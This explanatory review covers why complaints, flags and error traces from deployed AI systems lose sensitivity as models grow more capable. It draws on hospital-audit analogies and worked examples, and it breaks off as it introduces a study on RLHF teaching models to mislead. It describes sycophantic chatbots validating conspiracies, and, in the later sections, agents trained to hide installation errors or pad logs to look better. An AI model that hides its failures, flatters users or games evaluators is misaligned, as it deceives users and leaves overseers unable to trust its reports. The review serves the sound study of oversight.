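# Oversight signals that weaken as AI systems become more capable

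## What kinds of reports reveal harm from a deployed AI system?

Developers test an AI model before release, but no test covers everything that millions of people will ask of it, so developers and regulators also depend on evidence from actual use: complaints, thumbs-down ratings, and the retries and corrections recorded in logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US government, found that the methods and even the vocabulary for monitoring deployed systems are still immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued for formal systems to collect reports of harm.

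These signals can weaken as AI systems become more capable, sometimes because the systems do less harm. They can also weaken when the harm persists but is harder for people to see, trace back to the system, or object to.

A medical case report can reveal a harm that bypasses the ordinary channels completely. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had read about the ill effects of table salt and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. His bromide level was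 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answers included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. The man seems to have been content with the advice, since he followed it for three months and suspected the neighbour when he fell ill. A satisfied user has no reason to click thumbs-down, ask again or write to the company. The connection emerged only through a hospital, a poison control service and a journal article.

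### Complaints, flags and error traces

A complaint is a person's own account of what went wrong, sent to the company or a regulator or posted online. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was unusually likely to spread on social media because it seemed to affect everyone and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A fault that affects a small group and makes a dull screenshot is much less likely to get attention this way.

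A flag is a click on a thumbs-down or report button. Flagging takes a second, but people rarely do it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

Error traces are the retries, corrections, undone work and abandoned tasks that show something went wrong even when nobody complains. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts the traces found in conversation into rephrasing the request, telling the model it was wrong (with or without a correction) and asking for information it left out. Some traces come from the software rather than the user. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents, counts database errors and timeouts as well as abrupt exits by users.

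Traces far outnumber flags. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found these:

| What the user did | Count |
|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased it | 4,773 |
| Moved on too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complained to the assistant in the chat | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
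| Clicked "dislike" | 65 |

There were about 159 repeats for every dislike. Software identified the repeats by their similarity to the previous message, and a language model checked them. Not every repeat signals a failure, because people also repeat a request when they want another version. Another limitation is that the logs came only from users who had opted in. Even so, dislikes alone would have revealed very little of what annoyed these users.

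Like complaints and flags, most traces reveal a problem only if the user senses it first. Nam and colleagues looked for satisfaction and frustration in the tone of developers' next messages and found a usable signal in about 8% of turns. They warn that a developer can be happy with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

Drug regulators have long distinguished passive reporting of harm from active surveillance. In passive reporting, the regulator learns of a harm only when someone notices it and chooses to report it. The FDA, the US drug regulator, calls these spontaneous reports and stresses that they are unsolicited. Active surveillance means looking for harm in a defined population or sample, whether or not anyone has complained. The FDA's examples include sending questionnaires to patients who received a drug and reviewing medical records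 at selected hospitals.

Passive and active reporting both carry over to AI. Complaints and flags are passive because they depend on users coming forward, whereas a survey asks users directly. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns about their use of chatbots for emotional support. It found that 54.0% had encountered at least one of three harmful behaviours, in which the chatbot normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Participants still had to recognise and remember the behaviour, and encountering it does not necessarily mean they were harmed by it.

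Reading conversations directly avoids relying on the user's judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Error traces can serve the same purpose, but only if a developer searches a sample of logs for them.

Automated searching also misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that the people affected may be the only ones able to detect harms with diffuse effects.

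### From a harm to a usable report

A harm leads to a usable report only if someone notices that something is wrong, attributes it to the AI product and reports it, and the recipient recognises the report as evidence of a fault. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer sequence for public incident databases, with separate steps for whether a record survives and whether the event fits the database's definition.

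Whether affected people notice a fault depends heavily on what kind it is. They can easily recognise that code will not run, but if it runs and miscounts, they will not notice unless they check the total.

The man in the bromide case had noticed his fatigue, insomnia and unsteadiness, but he attributed his illness to the wrong cause.

Reporting fails mostly because it doesn't benefit the person reporting. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to developers not being motivated to interrupt their work, and Hong and colleagues observe that a click contributes almost nothing to the task at hand.

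Even when a report reaches the platform, the platform may not act on it. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, a few participants said that platforms had met their reports with deflection, blame or silence. One recalled a lead developer telling users on a forum that they must have said something the AI picked up on.

Channel sensitivity is the share of harms that produce a usable report in a given channel. Because a harm has to pass every step, it is a product of conditional probabilities:

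channel sensitivity = P(noticed) × P(attributed | noticed) × P(reported | attributed) × P(recognised | reported)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to the harms that survived the step before, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice 50% of harms, attribute 40% of those to the product and report 10% of those, and that the company recognises 90% of the reports. For 1,000 harms:

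| Step | Share that passes | Harms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 50% | 500 |
| Attributed to the product | 40% | 200 |
| Reported | 10% | 20 |
| Recognised by the receiver | 90% | 18 |

The sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8%, which is 18 usable reports per 1,000 harms, or about one in 56. Perfect handling of incoming reports would raise the 18 to only 20, because handling is the step with the least room for improvement in this example. Persuading people to report twice as many of the harms they already blame on the product would raise the 18 to 36.

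Some reporting channels are also more sensitive to harm than others, and their sensitivity changes over time. The harm in the bromide case was reported in the medical literature, but a thumbs-down button had almost no chance of detecting it. Drug reactions have long been under-reported, and the FDA notes that reporting rates vary with media attention, regulators' activity and the time since launch. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much the systems are used and how often use causes harm. To separate these factors, an analyst needs the number of uses or people exposed as a denominator, and no public figure exists for most AI harms.

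### People outside the chain

For some of the people AI systems harm, one of the four probabilities is close to zero.

Third parties often have no way to report harm from an AI system. Dai and colleagues say the people a system can affect include patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker, applicants whose bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and the families of chatbot users. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called someone the user had described "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The person described doesn't have the transcript and has no button for reporting the response.

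Gradual harms are hard to report because no particular moment prompts a complaint. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a flattering chatbot consistently made participants feel good in the moment, but over weeks of use they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice, most picked the sycophantic version over more balanced ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. None of its records contains a child's own account. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults who come to regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

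Some people blame themselves when an AI system gives a bad answer, though the evidence for this is indirect. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged other people's exchanges with AI, and in every scenario some of them blamed the human. The more experienced users were the ones who often attributed the problem to poor prompting. If people judge themselves the same way, experience with AI could make them quicker to notice a bad answer but slower to hold the product responsible for it.

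### One click, two uses

Developers use user feedback to shape a chatbot as well as to detect problems with it. They first train a model on a very large body of text and then refine its behaviour, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers now add other material, such as training data that models generate from written specifications, but Sharma and colleagues judge that human feedback still plays a central role.

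The same thumbs-down can therefore go to a team looking for faults or into the data for the next round of training. Nam and colleagues propose both uses for their measure of developers' tone. In either use, the rating records whether the user approved, which can differ from whether the response served the user's interests. Sharma and colleagues found that, in Claude's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at above-baseline rates. Such ratings would mislead a team looking for these harms, and training on them risks reinforcing the behaviour.

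### What "more capable" can mean

AI systems can become more capable in several ways, which affect reports differently. A model may make fewer errors. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, found that ChatGPT-4o did worse than the later ChatGPT-5. In one test conversation about vaccine conspiracies, the older model offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about vial tampering, followed by a fake internal denial. Where an improvement like this holds up in ordinary use, there are fewer harms to report, and a drop in complaints is good news.

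A model may also become more persuasive, which could affect reporting because users who find an answer convincing have less reason to check it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. The experiment did not test whether people check convincing answers less.

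Finally, a model may do more of its work out of the user's sight. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and web services, and may fail, retry and choose between sources before the user sees anything. Retries that a person would once have typed now take place between the agent and its tools. A system like the one in *TRACE* can find these retries if they remain in the logs, although Sidhu and colleagues caution that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for investigating incidents. A wrong choice that triggers no error message is harder to catch. If an agent takes last year's prices from the wrong table and totals them correctly, the user receives a spreadsheet that looks right and the log shows no errors.

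## When does a fall in complaints mean less harm?

A spreadsheet built on last year's prices produces no more complaints than a correct one, which is none, so a company that only counts complaints cannot tell them apart. When the count drops after a new release, the faults may have gone away, or people may have become less likely to notice and report them, or both.

### Faults, reports and the mix

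A fault is visible if the affected person can readily recognise it, and hidden otherwise. Polished writing can hide a fault that would be obvious in clumsy writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge chatbot errors, found that fluent wording and citations can keep people from noticing factual mistakes when they evaluate an answer.

Each type of fault has its own rate and its own chance of producing a usable report:

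reports = N × (f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + …)

N is the number of conversations, f₁ is the number of faults of the first type per conversation, and s₁ is the channel sensitivity for that type. For now, assume that every fault is one harm and that nobody complains without cause. Adding up the fault rates gives the total fault rate, F. Averaging the sensitivities, with common faults weighing more than rare ones, gives the average channel sensitivity, S. The formula then shortens to:

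reports = N × F × S

If two versions get equal use, N cancels, and reports fall in proportion to faults only if S stays constant. S can change even when people's habits do not, because it is an average over the mix of faults and a new version usually changes that mix.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to raw totals partly because a stable reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. But the assumption that the bias is stable is hard to justify for a product whose faults change with every release.

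This example uses invented numbers to show how far off the complaint count can be. People report 5% of visible faults and 0.1% of hidden ones, and each version handles a million conversations. In the last row, a hidden fault is assumed to do ten times as much damage as a visible one.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Hidden faults | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
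| Reports of visible faults | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Reports of hidden faults | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All reports | 501 | 26 | 28 |
| Average channel sensitivity | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Total damage | 20,000 | 10,500 | 30,500 |

Version 2 has 86% fewer faults than version 1, but reports fall by 95%, which overstates the improvement. An analyst who assumed that people still reported 4.6% of faults would estimate from the 26 reports that about 570 faults remained, when there are 1,500.

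In version 3 the hidden faults triple, and the company receives two more reports than it did for version 2. Compared with version 1, reports are down 94% and total damage is up by half. That increase assumes a hidden fault is ten times as bad as a visible one, but version 3 does more damage than version 1 at any ratio above 4.75. Many hidden faults go unnoticed because they are trivial. Others do more damage because they stay hidden, as in the bromide case, where the man poisoned himself over three months.

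Harm can also fall while the number of reports barely changes. Suppose the developer leaves the 10,000 visible faults of version 1 alone and cuts the hidden ones from 1,000 to 100. Total damage falls by 45%, to 11,000, but reports fall only from 501 to 500.

Unfounded complaints also complicate the comparison. If one conversation in 100,000 produces one, that adds about ten complaints per million conversations. Ten is small compared with version 1's 501, but it would be more than a quarter of the complaints about version 2. As the product improves, a larger share of its complaints are unfounded, and it becomes easier for staff to dismiss a real one.

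### What hospital audits found

Hospitals have measured both errors and reports, because auditors can find unreported errors in patient records. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, did this at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports on 1.2 of every 1,000. Of the 539 errors likely to harm a patient, staff had noticed 118 and reported 7. Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, a summary of the study, adds that staff may have spotted some errors without leaving any trace in the records.

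The hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors, so ranking the two hospitals by incident reports would have put them in the wrong order. Two hospitals are far too few to establish a general rule.

A later audit at two children's hospitals found 3.2 incident reports per 1,000 prescribing errors (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024, *Paediatric medication incident reporting*). Staff at one hospital were better at noticing errors than staff at the other, yet the reporting rates did not differ. Of 40 prescribing errors that harmed a child, staff noticed seven and reported four. Observers also watched nurses give medicines and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, none of which had an incident report, although 144 of them harmed a patient.

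Sensitivity can also change enormously over time. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined England's national reporting system. Acute hospitals sent it 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, when staff were just starting to use it, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The increase came largely from staff reporting a larger share of incidents, not from a sixteenfold rise in danger. Across hospitals, reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction, and Howell and colleagues advise against using them to judge safety. Mortality is a crude measure of safety, so this is weaker evidence than an audit, but it supports the same conclusion.

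The people reporting in these studies were trained staff. Spotting a fault in a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject is probably harder.

### Why fewer reports delay the next alarm

A fall in reports slows the detection of the next problem, even when the fall is due entirely to less harm. If reports arrive independently, a count with an expected value of n typically differs from n by about √n, its standard deviation. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count exceeds n by three standard deviations.

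Suppose a product normally gets m reports a week, and then the faults behind them double. After t weeks the normal total would be m × t, and the doubling has added another m × t on top. On average, the count reaches the alarm line when:

m × t = 3 × √(m × t), so m × t = 9

The wait is the time in which nine reports would normally arrive, which is about fifteen hours at 100 reports a week and nine weeks at one a week. Smaller rises take much longer. For a 50% increase, the wait is the time in which 36 reports would normally arrive, which is two and a half days at the higher rate and 36 weeks at the lower one.

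These figures are slightly optimistic. With only nine expected reports, the rule raises a false alarm about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.13% for large counts. An analyst who checks daily also risks a new false alarm with each check. For this reason, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use sequential tests in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. These tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often somebody checks, but they usually take longer to detect a real change.

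An increase in hidden faults is hard to detect from the total number of reports. If a million conversations is one week's traffic, version 1 gets 501 reports a week, one of them about a hidden fault. Doubling the hidden faults adds one report a week, and detecting that increase in the total would take 86 years by the three-standard-deviation rule. In version 2, it would take four and a half years because there are fewer visible faults to create noise. If staff could reliably sort the reports by type and track hidden faults separately, it would take nine weeks in either version.

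Sorting complaints therefore matters more here than how many arrive. Growth in use also helps, since ten times the traffic cuts each of these waits to a tenth. A company with hundreds of millions of users may still get plenty of reports about common problems, but it will get far fewer about a problem that affects one medical condition or one minority language.

### What lowers sensitivity

The developer produced Version 2 by fixing the visible faults first. Any team that works through its complaints in order of frequency will do the same, and average sensitivity will fall without anyone intending it. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) includes a measurement based on errors that users had noticed. On difficult conversations they had flagged for factual errors, the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor. OpenAI also found 52.5% fewer made-up claims on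 high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It did not describe those prompts as drawn from user flags, so hidden faults may well have fallen in this release too.

Sensitivity can also fall when developers train models to reduce reports. Training a model to get fewer thumbs-down clicks rewards wrong answers that nobody objects to as much as right ones.

People may also check the output less. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app than in other conversations, although they may have checked outside the conversation. If version 1's users caught and reported half as many faults of each type, its reports would drop from 501 to about 250 even though no faults had been fixed.

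Complaints may fall because harm has moved to people outside the complaint channel. A chatbot's bad answer mostly affects the person who asked, who can click a button to report it. An agent that emails a customer the wrong price harms someone who may not know that an AI wrote the message. A developer can also miss complaints when a business builds a product on its model, because those complaints go to the business. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company has limited visibility into what its customers build and cannot reliably link an agent's separate requests into one session.

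Finally, harm may resemble ordinary misfortune. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced harm that an earlier review had found among Medicare patients. Hospitals had failed to record half of it, in many cases because staff did not consider it harm. According to KFF Health News' *Many Hospitals Fail To Identify 'Harm Events' For Medicare Patients*, hospitals also struggled to distinguish harm from patients' underlying conditions.

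An older investigation by HHS OIG found that incident reporting systems had captured 14% of harm events. Staff did not perceive another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Failure to recognise harm as reportable therefore accounted for more than twice as many missed events as failure to file a report. An AI system that gives slightly worse advice on debt or a failing marriage would be at least as hard to catch, because debts and marriages also go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

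Public attention can hide a decline for a while. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that interest in AI inflates incident counts in news-based databases, while each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the proposal, under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

### What keeps sensitivity up

The simplest case is an improvement that removes faults of every type at the same rate. If version 1 had halved both visible and hidden faults, and users had behaved as before, reports would have halved too.

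A system can also disclose errors of its own that users might otherwise miss. OpenAI's announcement shows two models checking a user's algebra. Both begin by approving a wrong solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1, then substitute x = 3 and find that it doesn't satisfy the equation. The older model wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution. The newer one finds the user's mistake in rearranging the terms and solves the equation correctly. The older model's answer is still wrong, but its "Oops" gives the user a reason to look again. Without that admission, a user who trusted the initial approval would have accepted a wrong answer and not complained.

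Coding agents do something similar when they stop to ask. Anthropic found that on complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. A question reveals the agent's uncertainty before it causes a fault, provided the agent asks at the right moments. An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask at all, and Anthropic cautions that its agent may not ask at the right moments.

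Experience may make some users better at intervening. People with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also let it run without approving each step far more often. Because they supervised it differently, it is hard to say whether they missed more or fewer problems overall.

Reporting can also become easier or safer. Howell and colleagues found higher reporting rates at English hospitals where staff said management encouraged reports, kept them confidential and explained what had changed as a result. Rates were lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. The correlations were weak, none stronger than 0.26, and causation could run in either direction. Still, a company that made complaining easier would expect more complaints about an unchanged product, and should not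 treat the increase as evidence against the product.

The share of harm that hospitals captured may also have risen between the two American investigations, from 14% to about half. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says that hospitals may have improved. But the newer figure includes harm that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Are fewer complaints good news by default?

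There are good reasons to treat a fall in complaints as good news until somebody shows otherwise, especially when the fall is large. If complaints drop by 94% and the number of faults stays the same, sensitivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level. From version 1 to version 3, sensitivity falls only to a little under a fifth of its old level, and there are 68% fewer faults. A 20% drop in complaints is much weaker evidence, because a fall in sensitivity from 5% to 4% would be enough to produce it.

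Complaints also catch problems that automated monitoring misses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined silent failures, which occur while monitoring indicators stay green, in one working AI agent system. The user found 70% of them by direct observation. According to the study, this user was unusually attentive, and the data exclude failures that were still silent when the study ended. Even so, a company that stopped listening to users because their reports are incomplete would lose more than it gained.

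Sometimes a second measurement supports the optimistic reading. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, so real improvement is a likelier explanation than staff having stopped paying attention. Work counted as a success could still contain hidden faults.

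The default fails when a developer infers less harm from fewer faults. Version 3, for example, has fewer faults than version 1 but does more damage. A developer should also drop the default after any change that plausibly lowers sensitivity, such as training on the complaints or moving from chat to agents that work unsupervised.

The usual software dashboards will not settle whether a fall in complaints means less harm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of the verifiable public AI incidents it studied as silent. It points out that standard monitoring measures error rates, response times and availability, which show whether a response arrived but not whether it was right.

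A careful check of a random sample of conversations from before and after the change, with each fault graded by severity, would settle most cases. Complaints are nearly equal for versions 2 and 3, at 26 and 28, but a sample of 10,000 conversations from each would contain about 10 hidden faults for version 2 and 30 for version 3, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Matching the sampled faults to complaints would also give a rough estimate of sensitivity, at least for visible faults. Reviewers need more than the transcript, because if they read only what the user read, they will tend to miss the same faults. For example, to discover that an agent took its prices from the wrong table, a reviewer has to check them against the right one.

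To check whether people still notice faults, a developer can plant some and measure what share people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The commands never ran, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the figure may not apply to real work. Planting faults is also a poor way to measure very low reporting rates, because if people report 0.1% of hidden faults, a thousand planted ones would yield about one report.

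Duplicate reports of a problem can show how readily people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a method for estimating reporting rates from residents' reports to city agencies, without an independent count of the problems. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down, and how quickly further reports follow indicates how readily people in that area report such problems. This works for faults that many people encounter, such as a chatbot feature that breaks for everyone. Usually only one person sees a bad answer in a private conversation, so there are no duplicate reports to measure.

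A developer can combine a small unbiased sample with a large biased set of complaints. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which is about complaint handling in New York, describes a model by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that combined 1 million government inspection ratings with 9.6 million reports from residents. Using the model, they found that richer neighbourhoods reported problems at higher rates, which the reports alone could not have established.

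Complaints can also indicate who suffers most, even when the overall level of harm is unknown. Dai, Gradu and colleagues compare a group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, and no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 25% above the average. Then that group's risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 25% limit is an assumption that needs support from outside evidence.

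A developer that never measures sensitivity will not see it fall. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* raises a similar concern about technical methods such as reading a model's written reasoning. Developers do not routinely track the properties these methods depend on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

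## What happens when an AI system is trained on the feedback that should reveal its faults?

Training a model on user feedback changes what that feedback can reveal. A thumbs-up rewards everything in the answer, including any fault the user missed. After training, the model gives more answers like it, and later users are no more likely to object to them than the first user was.

Feedback also rewards good work, so training on it can remove faults. Whether it does depends largely on how much of the work the people giving feedback can see and on what they like to hear.

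### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. In one example, an agent that installs software can suppress error messages, and the user judges its work from the log.

Their model uses these quantities:

- G(s) is the true return, meaning the total value to the user of everything that happened in episode s.
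- O(s) is what the user sees of the episode, such as the log.
- B(s′ | o) is the user's belief, meaning the probability they give to episode s′ after seeing o.
- G_obs(s) is the return as it looks to the user, which is the average of G over the episodes they think possible:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Lang and colleagues assume that when people compare two episodes, they pick the better-looking one more reliably if the gap is large:

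P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (G_obs(first) − G_obs(second))))

Here β measures how consistent the person is. Given enough comparisons, a developer can infer from these probabilities the gap in G_obs between any two episodes. In standard RLHF, the developer assumes the evaluator has seen everything, and so mistakes gaps in G_obs for gaps in G. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs, and they use J for the average of G, which is what the user actually wants.

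An episode's overestimation error is how far G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is how far G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it is truly worse (lower J). An overjustifying agent puts too much effort into proving that it did well. "Deceptive" refers to the false belief and the reward for producing it, so the agent need not intend to deceive.

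### A failure that looks worth 5.5

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one is worth −5. A user who sees no error believes the installation is 70% likely to have succeeded, so they value it at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 points, whether or not it succeeded. The agent can also decline the job and explain why, which is worth 0, or print a long log that proves a success but wastes 2 points' worth of the user's time.

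| What the agent does | True return | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and explains why | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | 5.5 |
| Succeeds silently | 10 | 5.5 |
| Succeeds and prints the long log | 8 | 8 |

An agent that cannot do the job should decline. Training on this user's preferences instead favours hiding the failure, which appears to be worth 5.5, compared with 0 for declining. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than declining while the overestimation error rises from 0 to 10.5.

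An agent that can do the job should do it silently, which gives a true return of 10. However, evaluators estimate that return at only 5.5. Producing a long log lowers the true return to 8, but evaluators estimate it correctly, so training favours the log. This is called overjustification, because the agent has reduced the evaluators' underestimation error from 4.5 to 0 by doing something that lowers the true return.

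Making the user more suspicious helps only up to a point. If the user sees no error and believes success has probability q, they value the result at 15q − 5. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than declining when q is above one third, and better than showing the error when q is above zero. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of a similar installation task, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted. When they made the evaluator very suspicious, ordinary RLHF produced overjustification instead.

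### Why at least one of these failures must occur

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that the same episode always produces the same observation and that people choose according to the formula above. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and uses RLHF to find a policy with the highest possible J_obs. If this RLHF policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also have the highest J_obs, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one.

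The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero in any episode, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals G_obs − G. Averaged over episodes, this becomes:

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Moving from the optimal policy to the RLHF policy raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must increase or underestimation must decrease. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

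The theorem gives no estimate of how often the two policies differ or how much the user loses when they do. For some tasks, the best-looking policy is also the best one. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the agent takes the best available action and still looks better than it is.

An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly, understood the environment and updated their beliefs correctly would avoid this problem. Suppose a success is worth 10, a hidden failure −5 and a declined job 0, and an agent succeeds silently at 40% of its jobs and hides its failure in the other 60%. This evaluator would value silence at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1. That is 6 too high for each failure and 9 too low for each success, but the errors cancel because 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 × 9, so the evaluator's estimate of the agent is correct on average. The evaluator would prefer an agent that did the same 40% of jobs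 and declined the rest, since it would average 4.

Lang and colleagues call this kind of knowledge unrealistic. A user may well have been right that silence meant success 70% of the time with last month's model. Training then changes the policy, but the user keeps trusting silence as much as before.

One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator can see and how they form beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, and the modified algorithm found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information. If a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, no number of comparisons will reveal which setting the user prefers. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap ratings with a smaller number of expensive ones from people who can see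 everything.

### When people prefer to hear that they are right

Feedback can also go wrong when the whole answer is visible. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a false belief get one reward and all answers that correct it get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β now measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. If βΔ is 1, the odds rise to about 2.72 to 4, and the model agrees about 40% of the time. If raters prefer the correction and βΔ is −1, agreement falls to about 8%.

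In practice, rewards vary both among answers that agree with a false belief and among answers that correct it. Under weak optimisation, only the difference between the two groups' average rewards matters. Under strong optimisation, training can favour agreement even when correcting answers earn more on average, because a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. If a model almost never agrees with the false belief before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

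Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in publicly available reward models, also called preference models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

To test the prediction, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. So the same training can make a model more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others. A developer who looks only at the average could miss the questions where sycophancy rose.

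They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception may mark down the answer that corrects it. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. The models had 7 billion parameters and are small and old by today's standards.

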